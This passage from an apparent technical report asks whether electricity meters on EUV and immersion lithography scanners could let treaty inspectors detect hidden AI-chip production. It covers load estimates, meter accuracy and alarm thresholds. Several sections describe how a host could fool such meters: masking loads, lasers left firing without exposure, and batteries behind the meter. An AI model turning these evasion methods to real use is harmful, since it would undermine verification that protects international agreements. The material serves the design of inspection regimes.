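Putting an EUV scanner to sleep saves more than three times as much electricity as an immersion scanner uses. If the two shared a meter, ordinary changes in the EUV scanner's load could easily hide changes in the immersion scanner's load, so each immersion scanner would need its own meter.

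The drop from production to idle may nevertheless be easier to recognise on the DUV machine. The low estimate of that drop is zero for EUV but slightly above zero for DUV, because an excimer laser's charger must draw less power when the discharges stop. The charger's load should also rise and fall with the bursts, though capacitors in its power supply may smooth the pattern.

Inspectors could make the signal larger by metering the laser separately. If the fan uses 30 per cent of the laser's electricity in production and the standby supply 10 per cent, the charger uses the other 60. A pause would then cut the laser's load by more than half, compared with about a fifth for the whole scanner. A meter on the laser alone would miss the stages, so the best arrangement is probably one meter on each, with both inside the metering boundary. (Counting the laser's pulses would be a different kind of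 measurement.)

### The baseline will move

A reference measurement from one immersion scanner may not fit another. Fukuda (2014), in *UV Lasers*, reports data from customers' sites showing that Gigaphoton's 120-watt design used almost half the electricity of a competing type of laser. Fukuda worked in Gigaphoton's marketing team, so the comparison may overstate the difference, but even a much smaller one would matter to an inspector.

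A single scanner's load can change after maintenance, too. *Advances in DUV light source sustainability* (Roman, Kanawade and colleagues, 2017) reports that a new version of one Cymer laser chamber helped cut power use by about 15 per cent. Inspectors would have to know when a host replaced such a part and measure the machine again afterwards. Otherwise they could mistake production with a more efficient chamber for a lighter kind of work.

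ASML expects to change these loads. At the end of 2025, it had no target for energy per wafer pass on its DUV machines, but it planned to set one in 2026 and expected to release its first energy-saving upgrade for immersion systems the same year. As of early December 2026, neither the target nor a measured saving from the upgrade seems to be public. An upgrade that turned off unneeded equipment during idle would help inspectors by widening the gap between idle and production power, while one that made the laser or stages more efficient would narrow it.

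### Why the smaller machine matters

There are more immersion scanners than EUV scanners to watch, and fabs are adding them faster. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 130 immersion machines and 65 0.33-NA EUV machines, and planned to raise both by 30 per cent in 2027. Tom's Hardware also reports that even TSMC's 3-nanometre chips still use immersion DUV for most patterning steps.

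Immersion scanners can also replace EUV for some fine layers, as SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chips show. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, a fab prints a coarse set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two lines of film for each original. Repeating the coating and removal gives four. Further exposures cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

Most of the extra work therefore happens on other machines. imec calculated that an EUV scanner would have to print 110 wafers an hour for EUV patterning to use as little electricity as immersion quadruple patterning on the finest metal layers. At that speed, an EUV scanner of that period, drawing 1.31 megawatts, would use about 12 kilowatt-hours per pass, the same as 22 immersion passes. A fab would expose one layer far fewer than 22 times, so deposition and etching must account for most of the energy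 on the immersion route. A scanner meter would register only the few exposures, and inspectors would need to know how many each layer takes to estimate finished wafers from running hours.

That estimate could be large even for one machine. ASML says its latest immersion scanners can process more than 6,000 wafers a day. If a chip made without EUV needed 60 immersion passes (an invented round number), one scanner could supply all the immersion exposures for 100 wafers a day. At 60 H100-sized chips per wafer, that is 6,000 chips a day before subtracting defective ones, though they would be less advanced than chips made with EUV.

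On the immersion route, scanners would use only about 33 kilowatt-hours per wafer, because each pass uses so little. Twenty passes on an NXE:3800E would use 110 kilowatt-hours, and that wafer would still need its DUV layers. A host trying to print wafers secretly would therefore need less power on the immersion route, and a smaller power supply is easier to hide.

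## Can production be told apart from idling and calibration?

A power meter should show fairly clearly when an EUV scanner is in sleep mode or when its host has shut it down for a month. It can't distinguish test wafers from products, because fabs calibrate scanners by exposing test wafers with the same light and at about the same power as the wafers they sell. A load trace can set an upper limit on the hours a scanner spent exposing wafers. Whether it can also distinguish exposing from idling depends on the machine and on how the host runs it.

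### What a scanner does between products

Fabs classify a machine's time using SEMI's E10 standard, first published in 1986. The current version divides all of that time into six states that can't overlap. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* explains how fabs use these states. The table below applies them to a scanner. Its last column is inferred from the loads of the machine's parts, not measured.

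| E10 state | What the scanner is doing | Exposing wafers? | Likely load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | Printing product wafers | Yes | Production |
| Standby | Waiting for wafers, a mask or an operator | No | Idle or sleep |
| Engineering | Experiments, setting up new products | Usually | Production, often in short runs |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, then tests | Mostly at the end | Low or irregular, then production |
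| Unscheduled downtime | Fault-finding and repair, then tests | Mostly at the end | Low or irregular, then production |
| Non-scheduled | Holidays, installation, long shutdowns | No | Sleep or near zero |

E10 sorts a scanner's time partly by purpose, but a meter detects only activity. In the engineering state, a scanner works normally but engineers use it for experiments, many of which involve real exposures. Fabs that keep E10 records could give them to inspectors as the log to check against the load trace, but the trace wouldn't confirm that an hour logged as engineering was really spent on experiments.

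Calibration happens often but takes little exposure time. *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method* (Padiy, Menchtchikov and Middlebrooks, 2011), an ASML patent application, describes software that brings a scanner back to a fixed baseline "each day (or so)". The fab exposes a monitor wafer through a special mask, and a separate tool measures the printed marks. The software then calculates how far the scanner's focus and overlay (how well one layer lines up with another) have drifted, and the scanner corrects for this on later product wafers. If a fab exposed ten monitor wafers a day (an invented number), a scanner running at 230 wafers an hour would finish them in less than three minutes.

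Fabs run other test wafers too. *Enhanced methodology of focus control and monitoring on scanner tool* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes periodic checks for particles, defects and stability. To set up a new product layer, engineers may also expose a focus-exposure matrix, a wafer with the same pattern repeated at different focus and dose settings, and pick the best combination. The scanner also checks alignment and focus on every product wafer. These checks probably don't show up separately in the load trace, because they are part of the normal wafer pass and ASML's two-stage machines can measure one wafer while exposing another.

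After a gas refill or a part replacement, engineers typically fire the light source without a wafer until its output is stable. This conditioning draws nearly the same power as exposure, although the stages can stay still. An excimer laser in heavy use might need a refill about every ten days.

Repairs take up much more time. In *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, van Gerven (2026) reports that ASML's 0.55-NA machines were available 84 per cent of the time in July, with a target of 90 per cent by the end of 2026 and 93 per cent later. At 84 per cent, a machine is unavailable for about 1,400 hours a year, and at 93 per cent for about 600. These hours depend on how availability is calculated. Two of the four methods Robinson lists count engineering time as available, so a machine with 90 per cent availability could still spend hundreds of hours on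 experiments.

The longest gaps usually result from business decisions. For example, a fab might turn a machine off for a month in a downturn. Some fabs also keep machines in "soft idle", meaning a machine could run but must first be requalified, or tested to show that it still prints correctly. Robinson gives the example of a fab that brings such a machine back for a few days while another is down for maintenance.

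### Which of these can a meter recognise?

Sleep and long shutdowns are easy to tell apart from production, because turning off an EUV scanner's drive laser cuts power use by about 400 kilowatts, and a full shutdown cuts it further. A long repair with the laser off should look much like sleep, perhaps with short bursts of power as engineers test parts.

Idling is harder to tell apart from production, because an EUV scanner waiting with its laser on may draw as much power as one in production, and an immersion scanner's load drops by only an estimated 9 to 67 kilowatts when it idles.

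Test wafers are the hardest to tell apart from production, because the scanner exposes them too. Timing offers some help, since a fab may expose monitor wafers only a few at a time, while a standard wafer carrier holds up to 25 wafers, which take about six and a half minutes at 230 an hour. A full night of steady exposure would therefore be hard to explain as calibration. But engineers also run whole carriers of experimental wafers, and a host could expose product wafers in small groups.

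The simplest answer is to count every exposure as production and grant a fixed allowance for testing. Even a small allowance could hide some production. Fifteen minutes a day at 200 wafers an hour is 50 wafer passes, enough for the EUV layers of two and a half finished wafers if each needs twenty passes. At sixty H100-sized chips per wafer, that is about 55,000 chips a year from one scanner, before defects and assuming that the host can make the other layers. An allowance for research would have to be much larger, so inspectors would probably need to track the wafers as well as the power use.

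### How much room is there for hidden work?

Scanners can process many more wafers than they usually do. *EUV Industrialization*, an ASML presentation (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), reports that one NXE:3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022, and that one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week that June. Three thousand a day is 125 an hour, or 78 per cent of its rated 160 wafers an hour, so even on a record day the scanner averaged less than its rated speed.

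Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, used ASML's published totals to estimate a much lower average of 904 wafers a day per EUV scanner at the end of 2022. Chen fitted a curve to fill in missing quarters, but a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. ASML's chart appears to show 59 million wafers exposed by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later. The difference, spread over an average of 154 machines, is about 925 a day each. Both estimates count every machine shipped, including those that customers were still installing, so working machines averaged somewhat more. Maas and colleagues also report that 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers each in 2022, which is at least 1,370 a day.

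Chen considers several explanations for the low average. If the scanners ran at 120 wafers an hour or more, they must have been idle over 60 per cent of the time. But they may have run more slowly, because some layers could need doses above 100 millijoules per square centimetre, over three times the dose that ASML uses for its ratings. The published totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

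A good load trace can show that a scanner is idle for most of the day, so the host can't easily use those hours in secret. But if high doses slow a scanner to 45 wafers an hour, it makes 900 wafer passes in 20 hours of exposure, while inspectors who multiply those hours by the rated 160 an hour get 3,200. Even with a perfect meter, the host could make up to 2,300 undeclared passes a day by lowering the dose and running faster. Inspectors could narrow that gap only by learning about the dose or counting the wafers.

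These figures are old, and there seems to be no newer public average for the main EUV fleet, though there is a rough one for the 0.55-NA machines. Van Gerven reports ten of them in use and more than 1.35 million exposures by mid-July 2026. AI-generated notes on ASML's first-quarter results, posted online in *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (業績會第一現場, 2026), give a total of over 500,000 wafers. If the two totals count the same thing and are three months apart, each machine averaged roughly 900 wafers a day, compared with the 3,240 a day (135 an hour) that the newest model can expose. Customers are still preparing these machines for volume production, so the average may soon rise.

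TSMC's machines look busier. Each spends an estimated 1,600 hours a year in a low-power state, though some idle time may not trigger that state. At 200 wafers an hour, one machine could make 320,000 wafer passes in those hours. At the same twenty passes and sixty chips per wafer, that would cover the EUV layers of almost a million chips a year. Even a busy fab therefore has plenty of idle time to monitor.

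### Inferring what a machine is doing from its power

Engineers in other industries have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to save energy. Non-intrusive load monitoring means working out what individual machines are doing from power readings, often from a single meter that serves many of them. None of the studies below covers a scanner, but some involve tasks fairly close to an inspector's.

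In *Machine level energy data analysis*, Carvalho, Cosgrove and colleagues monitored the power supply of a single computer-controlled milling machine. Their software cuts the load trace into windows one product cycle long, describes the shape of each window with a few numbers, and sorts the windows by shape into two groups, which it labels production and idle. It then divides the production time by the known cycle time to get the number of parts. The software counted the parts correctly on batches of a single product at an Irish factory.

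That machine was an easy case because it drew more than three times as much power in production as when idle. Over 19 days, it used 326 kilowatt-hours in 175 hours of production and 161 kilowatt-hours in 288 hours of idling, for average draws of about 1.9 and 0.6 kilowatts. The estimated ratio of production to idle power is between 1 and 1.3 for an EUV scanner with its laser on, and about 1.1 to 2.2 for an immersion scanner.

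A broader test gave less impressive results. Petruschke, Elserafi and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Identification of Energy Efficiency Measures for Machine Tools*, recorded power once a second on 35 metal-cutting machines and had experts label almost 2,500 hours as working, operational (ready but waiting) or standby. They trained each classifier on 34 machines, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every machine. The best classifier was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for always guessing "working".

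An error rate of 16 per cent would mean about 1,400 misclassified hours a year on one scanner, though mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. Treaty inspectors should do better, because they could record the same scanner in each state beforehand, whereas the classifier was tested on a machine that wasn't in its training data. But inspectors would also have to allow for a host trying to fool the software, which factory owners trying to save energy don't do.

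Production is harder to tell apart from idling and calibration when machines share a meter. *SEDR-Seq2P* (Haddad, Jerbi and Smaali, 2026) estimated the loads of eight industrial machines from one site meter, using 111 days of readings taken once a second. The average "match rate", which measures how well estimated and actual operation overlap, was 0.88, ranging from 0.83 for one milling machine to 0.95 for one exhaust fan. That is accurate enough to find wasted energy, but probably not accurate enough to support accusing a country of cheating.

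A fab also has rows of nearly identical scanners, which is about the worst case for this method. Rifat, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Real Time NILM Based Power Monitoring of Identical Induction Motors*, tested a model on three identical 50-watt motors and some light bulbs, with a reading about every five seconds. The model estimated total energy reasonably well but had trouble attributing it to individual motors, particularly when several ran at once. Faster readings might help, and a separate meter on each scanner would avoid the problem.

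There is also little data to learn from. *Industrial Energy Disaggregation with Digital Twin-generated Dataset and Efficient Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that methods that work on household appliances struggle in factories, where loads vary continuously and overlap. The paper uses a simulated dataset because no comprehensive public one existed.

### Hiding activity from an honest meter

A host can change what the meter records without tampering with it, most simply by never using sleep mode. If the drive laser stays on all year, the load trace may never drop far enough to show when exposure stopped. This needs no extra equipment and has an innocent explanation. SEMI found that many chipmaking machines have no sleep mode and stay in a high-energy standby state. Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab* reports that most support equipment runs whether or not a machine is processing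 wafers, partly because the next batch may be about to arrive.

Such a host leaves a long record in which the machine never enters sleep mode. That record doesn't prove cheating, but it doesn't show that the machine was idle either. As with other ways of padding the load, the host gains only if inspectors accept its log as proof that the machine was waiting.

A host could also add a masking load, which is power drawn to hide what the machine is doing. For example, a bank of heaters could switch on whenever exposure stops, so that idling looks like production. Filling a gap of 270 kilowatts for 1,600 hours would take 432 megawatt-hours, which costs about $43,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is negligible next to the price of an EUV scanner.

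Inspectors could find the heaters during a search, though, or notice that they draw current differently from a laser's power supply. The timing might also be slightly off whenever the heaters switch on or off. An EUV scanner's laser may be a better masking load, because it can keep firing between tin droplets without making any EUV light. The current would look like production because the same laser would be drawing it. An excimer laser could similarly fire with its shutter closed.

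The host can make idling look like production by adding load, but to make production look like idling, it needs power that doesn't pass through the meter during exposure. That power could come from an unmetered supply or a battery behind the meter. The battery charges while the scanner is idle and supplies the extra power when the scanner exposes wafers, so the load trace stays flat.

Most research on this question comes from people who want to protect household privacy from smart meters. *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid* (2018) credits Kalogridis and colleagues with the "Best-Effort" method, which uses a battery to keep the metered load as steady as possible. *Load Shaping Based Privacy Protection in Smart Grids* (2020) explains that a large enough battery keeps the load perfectly flat, but a smaller one can't absorb changes when it is full or empty, so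 appliance use becomes visible in the metered load.

McLaughlin and colleagues tried to fix this with three target loads instead of one. When the battery is nearly full, the system lowers the target so that the battery drains, and when it is nearly empty, the system raises the target so that it recharges. Between these changes, the metered load stays flat. But an observer can still learn something from the steps between levels about how much energy the house has been using.

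Batteries may also be worse than masking loads at hiding individual machines. *Load Hiding of Household's Power Demand* (2014) compares a battery with a controllable appliance, using data from real homes. Both improved household privacy overall, but only the controllable appliance made individual appliances harder to identify.

Newer methods are more flexible. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026), software learns to use a battery to inject misleading appliance signatures into the meter readings. The paper acknowledges that the same method could hide energy theft. It also notes that the battery changes the timing of metered energy use but not how much energy the house uses, which matters more for inspectors.

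Homeowners mostly want to hide when they boil a kettle, and a battery can do that. But inspectors can also add up the energy used over days or weeks, and that total would include the energy used for secret production. The table below uses the estimates for each type of scanner to show how large a battery would be needed to hide one hour of production a day, and how much the average load would rise if the battery recharged evenly over the day. Battery losses would add perhaps a tenth.

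| Scanner and declared state | Extra power in production | Battery energy for one hour | Rise in average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, idle | 27 kW | 27 kWh | about 1% |
| EUV, idle with laser on | 0 to 270 kW | 0 to 270 kWh | 0 to 1.3% |
| EUV, asleep | 400 to 670 kW | 400 to 670 kWh | 3 to 6% |

For the immersion scanner, about half of an ordinary electric car's battery would be enough. The average load would rise by about 1 per cent, which a host could blame on ageing parts or a warm week unless inspectors had a very good baseline. Making production look like sleep is much harder, because it takes several car batteries' worth of storage and raises the average load by several per cent.

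None of these batteries is too large for a fab to install, and according to the review of smart-grid metering, cost is a limit mainly for households. Many factories already have backup batteries for sensitive equipment, so finding one wouldn't prove much. Inspectors should therefore put their meter between the battery and the scanner, where it would record the scanner's own load unless the host had another battery closer to the machine.

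### Requiring idle machines to sleep

An agreement could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring a scanner to be in sleep mode whenever it isn't exposing wafers. An EUV scanner would then spend nearly all its time either in production or in sleep, and its power draw differs by at least 400 kilowatts between the two. The rule would also help against masking loads, since firing the laser all day would itself be a violation.

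The industry is already moving this way to save money. TSMC reports that its energy-saving programme for EUV machines maintains production capacity. In May 2026 DIGITIMES reported that ASML was working with customers on a sleep mode to replace long periods of standby. *Being "Idle" to Make Money* (2018) explains SEMI's standards for the communication involved. One of them, E175, covers how a machine signals its pumps and other support equipment to save energy, and how they return to full performance when wafers arrive.

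The host would still control when its machines sleep, but inspectors could see the drop in power themselves, so they wouldn't have to trust the host.

Some idle time would remain. A laser can't sleep during every pause between wafers, so the rule has to allow pauses up to some length, and a host could claim many pauses just under it. Twenty ten-minute pauses a day would add up to more than three hours. It would probably be better to count all time with the laser on as production and let the host decide when sleep is worth the trouble. A host could then keep its machine ready at all times, but doing so would use up its permitted hours.

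This works less well for immersion scanners. TSMC is still evaluating a similar feature for its DUV machines, and no good public estimate exists of how much power it would save. Until one does, inspectors may have to meter the laser separately from the rest of the scanner, or require the host to switch the laser off completely.

Shutting down more of the scanner disrupts production more. Turning off only the drive laser leaves the vacuum and temperature control running. ASML describes doing this for short intervals during operation, so the restart is presumably quick. If the agreement required a full shutdown, the host would have to pump down an EUV scanner again, wait for its mirrors and stages to reach a steady temperature, and requalify it. There seems to be no public figure for how long this takes, but the machine would be less stable in the meantime, and a fab that had to do it often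 would lose a lot of output.

Frequent shutdowns would also create more exposures that inspectors can't identify from meter readings. If requalification took one hour of exposure (another invented number), a host that restarted its scanner every week would have an excuse for 52 hours of exposure a year. At 200 wafers an hour, that is 10,400 wafer passes, enough for the EUV layers of about 31,000 chips. Full shutdown therefore makes most sense for machines that are meant to stay off for months, with inspectors present when the host restarts them.

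## How precise do the electricity meters need to be?

An ordinary billing-grade meter that records power once a minute could detect secret production on an EUV scanner whose host says it is in sleep mode. A better meter would add very little in this case or in harder ones, where the machine's load varies too much on its own or doesn't change when exposure begins.

### From chips to kilowatt-hours

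How much precision inspectors need depends on how many chips they are trying to find. Nvidia's B200 is a convenient example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes it as two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres each. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ πR²/A − 2πR/√(2A)

where A is the area of a die and R is the usable radius of the wafer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset of chip components leaves 3 millimetres unused at the edge, so R is 147 millimetres and the answer is about 62 dies. That may be slightly low. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* fits roughly 72 dies of 762 square millimetres on a wafer, where the formula gives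 65.

Many of those dies don't work, and some working dies are lost when the packaging fails. Epoch AI assumes that 40 to 70 per cent of B200 dies pass testing, most likely 60 per cent, and that 65 to 95 per cent of packages do. Each B200 uses two dies, so if 60 per cent of dies and 80 per cent of packages pass, a wafer with 62 dies gives about 15 finished B200s. The lowest pass rates give about 8 and the highest about 21.

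TrendForce (2026) reported in April that Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's B200, was moving into mass production, and that production plans for the later Rubin Ultra still had two dies per chip, despite rumours of four. If the dies stay about the same size, a wafer will still provide about as many chips, but each chip will be faster.

In *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, ASML's chief financial officer puts the average for an advanced logic wafer at 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025, rising to 25 to 30 in 2030 (Dassen, 2024). These figures count one exposure on a 0.55-NA machine as two on a 0.33-NA machine. Twenty passes is therefore a fair round number for now, though the B200's process is a few years old and may need fewer.

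The precision the meters need depends on how small a run inspectors should try to find. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so half a wafer of B200s would cross the draft agreement's threshold of sixteen H100s. Half a wafer takes less than three minutes of EUV time, and a power meter can't reasonably be expected to detect so short a run. But chips also need a data centre to be useful, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. A run of 1,000 wafers would give about 15,000 B200s, or 34,000 H100 equivalents, which is well inside that range. It would also be easy to overlook in production statistics, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs made about 1.1 million wafers with 3- and 5-nanometre-class processes in the last quarter of 2025.

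Here is that run worked through for an NXE:3800E. The example is illustrative, and its power figures are the estimates from earlier sections.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer passes | 1,000 wafers × 20 | 20,000 |
| Machine time | 20,000 ÷ 230 an hour | 87 hours |
| Energy above sleep | 87 hours × 400 kW | 35 MWh |
| The machine's annual energy | 1.26 MW × 8,760 hours | 11,000 MWh |
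| A 0.2% error in the annual total | 0.002 × 11,000 MWh | 22 MWh |
| A 0.5% error in the annual total | 0.005 × 11,000 MWh | 55 MWh |

The hidden run adds about 0.3 per cent to the annual total. A meter with a 0.5 per cent error could miss it completely, and one with a 0.2 per cent error would barely show it. (The 1.26 megawatts includes cooling and gases. With 0.9 megawatts of electricity alone, the two errors shrink to 16 and 39 megawatt-hours, which doesn't help much.)

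Even with a perfect meter, inspectors couldn't spot the 87-hour run from the annual total alone. Eighty-seven hours is 1 per cent of a year, and TSMC's scanners seem to spend about 18 per cent of the year in a low-power state. Inspectors would have to know independently whether a machine should have been in that state for 18 per cent of the year or 17.

The load trace reveals far more than the annual total. Wafers leave the scanner for other processing between passes, so if the batch stayed together, the 87 hours would be split into twenty sessions of about 4.3 hours each, spread over weeks. At the start of each session, the load would jump by 400 kilowatts from a sleep level of about 500, an 80 per cent rise that inspectors would see within a minute or two. A host could split the work among ten scanners, which would cut the extra energy on each to 3.5 megawatt-hours a year, too little to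 distinguish from the error in any annual total, but all ten load traces would still show the jump.

The 87 hours is also close to the shortest time the host could manage at that dose. An older scanner averaged 78 per cent of its rated speed on the record day that Maas and colleagues report. At the same percentage of its own rated speed, an NXE:3800E would need about 111 hours.

### What an accuracy class covers

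Meters for large loads usually follow IEC 62053-22, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard whose current edition (IEC, 2020) sets out three accuracy classes, called 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The number is the largest error allowed over most of the meter's range, as a percentage of the reading. A class 0.2S meter that reads 900 kilowatts should be within 1.8 kilowatts of the true value. The S marks a meter that stays accurate at small currents, though the error allowed for class 0.2S doubles to 0.4 per cent between 1 and 5 per cent of the meter's nominal current.

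These limits apply under good conditions. Meters become less accurate at low load and when the current contains harmonics, which are distortions of the smooth mains wave, according to *Frequently asked questions* (2021) by Clipsal, a maker of electrical equipment. A drive laser's power supplies may well produce harmonics, so inspectors should test their meters on a real scanner as well as in a laboratory.

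The meter also doesn't see the full current. A scanner drawing 900 kilowatts from a three-phase supply at 400 volts takes about 1,300 amperes, far too much to run through a meter. A current transformer around each cable produces a small copy of the current, typically up to 5 amperes, and the meter measures that. The transformer has its own error. A good one adds up to another 0.2 per cent at normal loads, so the worst case for the pair is about 0.4 per cent. If the two errors are unrelated, a more likely figure is

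√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 per cent

Even a good meter gives poor readings if its current transformer is inaccurate or the wrong size. In the previous edition of the standard, IEC (2016) notes that only transformers of classes 0.2S and 0.5S are accurate enough to operate these meters. According to the 2020 edition, the specified range of ordinary transformers starts at 5 per cent of nominal current, while that of the special ones for S-class meters starts at 1 per cent. An immersion scanner draws only about 180 amperes. If an installer reused a 4,000-ampere transformer from a feeder that supplies a whole row of machines, the scanner's current would be about 4.5 per cent of nominal, which is below the specified range of an ordinary transformer.

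The standard has limits that matter for a treaty. It covers type tests, which check a meter's design but not the accuracy of each meter produced, so inspectors would need to calibrate their own. It also leaves out tampering, partly because published tests would help fraudsters. In the 2020 edition, IEC added a test of how meters perform when the load current changes quickly. This is useful because a scanner that works in short bursts could produce that kind of load, and a meter built to the older edition might not have passed such a test.

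### Why a steady error hardly matters

Suppose a meter reads 0.2 per cent too high and also adds a fixed offset b. When the true power is P, it shows

reading = 1.002 × P + b

Subtracting the two o'clock reading from the three o'clock reading removes the constant offset b and leaves 1.002 times the true change. A 400-kilowatt step would read as 400.8 kilowatts, and even a meter that read 2 per cent high would show 408. Either reading is accurate enough to tell that the laser has come on.

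Errors that change between the two readings don't cancel. In its meter rules, Australia's measurement institute, NMI (2022), uses separate terms for a meter's intrinsic error, for the shift that an "influence quantity" such as temperature can cause, and for how well the meter stays accurate in use (durability). Only fast shifts matter when comparing one hour with the next, because a meter that drifted steadily by 0.2 per cent over a year would move by about 0.00002 per cent in an hour.

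Steady errors matter when inspectors compare readings from different instruments. If they compare the electricity a scanner uses with the heat in its cooling water, both meters' errors affect the result, and heat meters are usually less accurate than electricity meters. Steady errors also affect the result if inspectors measure one scanner and use its figures to judge another.

### Resolution and sampling rate

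An accurate meter can still be too coarse or too slow. Resolution is the smallest change a meter can record. Some billing meters count energy in whole kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour in one minute is 60 kilowatts, so a minute-by-minute record from such a meter would move in steps of 60 kilowatts. An immersion scanner's change of about 27 kilowatts between idle and production would be hard to see, however good the meter's accuracy class. Inspectors should ask for a meter that records power directly, to a tenth of a kilowatt or so.

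Sampling rate is how often the meter records a reading. At 230 wafers an hour, a wafer takes about 16 seconds and a lot of 25 takes about six and a half minutes. Each reading is an average over the interval, so the longer the interval, the less a short burst of work raises it. When an EUV scanner otherwise in sleep mode processes a single lot, a one-minute reading rises by the full 400 kilowatts, a quarter-hour reading by at most 174, an hourly reading by 43 and a daily reading by less than 2.

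One reading a minute is enough to detect individual lots. One reading a second would give about fifteen readings per wafer. If the load dips while the scanner swaps wafers, inspectors could use these faster readings to count wafers directly and catch a host that secretly lowers the dose to print more wafers in the same hours. Nobody seems to have published a power trace that shows whether the dips exist.

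Taking readings even faster has little obvious use. Maas and colleagues give a rated throughput for wafers with 96 fields each, which works out to about six fields a second. To follow the fields, a meter would need more than twelve readings a second, and probably several times that. Mains current completes fifty cycles a second in most countries, so a meter that averages power over whole cycles can take at most about fifty readings a second. Capacitors in the scanner's power supplies might also blur the signal from individual fields, and a host would have good reason to object, since field timing could reveal details of its process.

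### Telling a step from ordinary variation

An idle scanner's power draw varies as pumps switch on and off and heaters respond to the room temperature. Inspectors therefore have to choose a level above which they treat a reading as suspicious. If they set it too low, they accuse honest hosts, and if they set it too high, they miss production.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the one-minute readings when the scanner isn't exposing, a measure of how far they typically stray from their average. Let S be the step in power when exposure starts, and put the alarm level at z standard deviations above the average. If the readings follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount during production, then

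false alarms per year = 525,600 × Q(z)

share of production minutes missed = Q(S/σ − z)

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year, and Q(x) is the chance that a reading lands more than x standard deviations above its average. Setting z to 4.6 gives about one false alarm a year. With a step of eight standard deviations, the test then misses about one production minute in 3,000. At six it misses about 8 per cent, and at three about 95 per cent.

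No scanner seems to have a public figure for σ. Inspectors could measure it by sealing a machine in each state for a few weeks. The examples below assume σ is 3 per cent of the load before exposure starts. For an EUV scanner, that load is about 500 kilowatts in sleep mode and 900 kilowatts when idle with the laser on.

For the immersion scanner, a reasonable example is a run of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, because SMIC can make them without EUV. According to Epoch AI, each chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres and roughly half the performance of an H100. By the same formula, 137 such dies fit on a wafer. If half of them work and 90 per cent of packages succeed (both assumed), a wafer yields about 31 chips, and 1,000 wafers yield the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s. SMIC would process that many wafers in about half a day at the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm,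 conservatively expected its advanced fabs to reach in 2026.

At an invented 60 immersion passes per wafer and 310 wafers an hour, the run takes 194 hours of scanner time. Production draws 27 kilowatts more than idling, so the run uses an extra 5.2 megawatt-hours. The scanner uses about 1,100 megawatt-hours a year, and a 0.5 per cent error in that total is 5.5 megawatt-hours, slightly more than the run adds. The annual total is therefore about as unhelpful as it was for EUV.

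The next table applies the test to both machines, with one expected false alarm a year in each row.

| Exposing, compared with | Step | Assumed σ | Step ÷ σ | Minutes of the run that raise an alarm | What limits detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, asleep | 400 kW | 15 kW | 27 | All 5,200 | Only how often the meter records |
| EUV, idle at 900 kW, if production draws 270 kW more | 270 kW | 27 kW | 10 | All 5,200 | Variability of the load |
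| Immersion, idle, middle estimate | 27 kW | 2.9 kW | 9 | All 11,600 | Variability of the load |
| Immersion, idle, low estimate | 9 kW | 3.5 kW | 2.6 | About 250 of 11,600 | Variability of the load |
| EUV, idle at 900 kW, if production draws the same | 0 kW | 27 kW | 0 | None | Physics of the machine |

The step in load when an EUV scanner enters sleep mode is easy to detect. Even if the scanner's load varied by 10 per cent, more than three times the assumed amount, the step would still be eight standard deviations high.

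With the low estimate for immersion, the test misses 98 per cent of production minutes, but it is much more likely to catch a long run than a single lot. The run lasts for more than a week of machine time and would set off 250 alarms in a year that should have had one, which would be very hard to explain.

### When the load drifts slowly

That result assumes that each minute's variation is independent of the next minute's, which is often untrue. If warm weather raises an immersion scanner's idle load by 4 kilowatts for a week, the increase is almost half the size of a 9-kilowatt step, and an honest host will trigger repeated false alarms. Averaging won't help, because every reading that week is high. A cheat could also save its secret work for cool weeks.

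It would be better to compare each reading with those just before it. Exposure starts within seconds, while weather and ageing parts take hours or months. Suppose inspectors average the ten minutes before a possible start and the ten minutes after it. If the fast variation really is random, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/10) ≈ 0.45σ

which raises the low immersion case from 2.6 standard deviations to 5.8. Sessions shorter than ten minutes would show up less clearly, and a host could blur the start by fading a masking load in or out. Still, this removes most of the slow drift without any improvement to the meter.

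Real loads also produce more extreme readings than a bell curve predicts. A large pump starting up could cause a spike that would be almost impossible under the formula. Inspectors could ignore any rise in power shorter than three minutes, since a full lot takes six, but a host could then avoid detection by printing a few wafers at a time.

False alarms also add up across a treaty. At one a year per machine, 300 EUV scanners would produce one on most days, and inspectors would soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the alarm level from 4.6 to 5.6 standard deviations cuts the expected number to fewer than two a year for all 300. On a sleeping EUV scanner, the higher level doesn't weaken detection, because the step is so large. On an immersion scanner in the low case, the secret run would set off about 15 alarms instead of 250.

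### What a better meter would buy

The meter's own random error adds to the load's variation, but it adds very little. The two combine as

total variation = √(load variation² + meter variation²)

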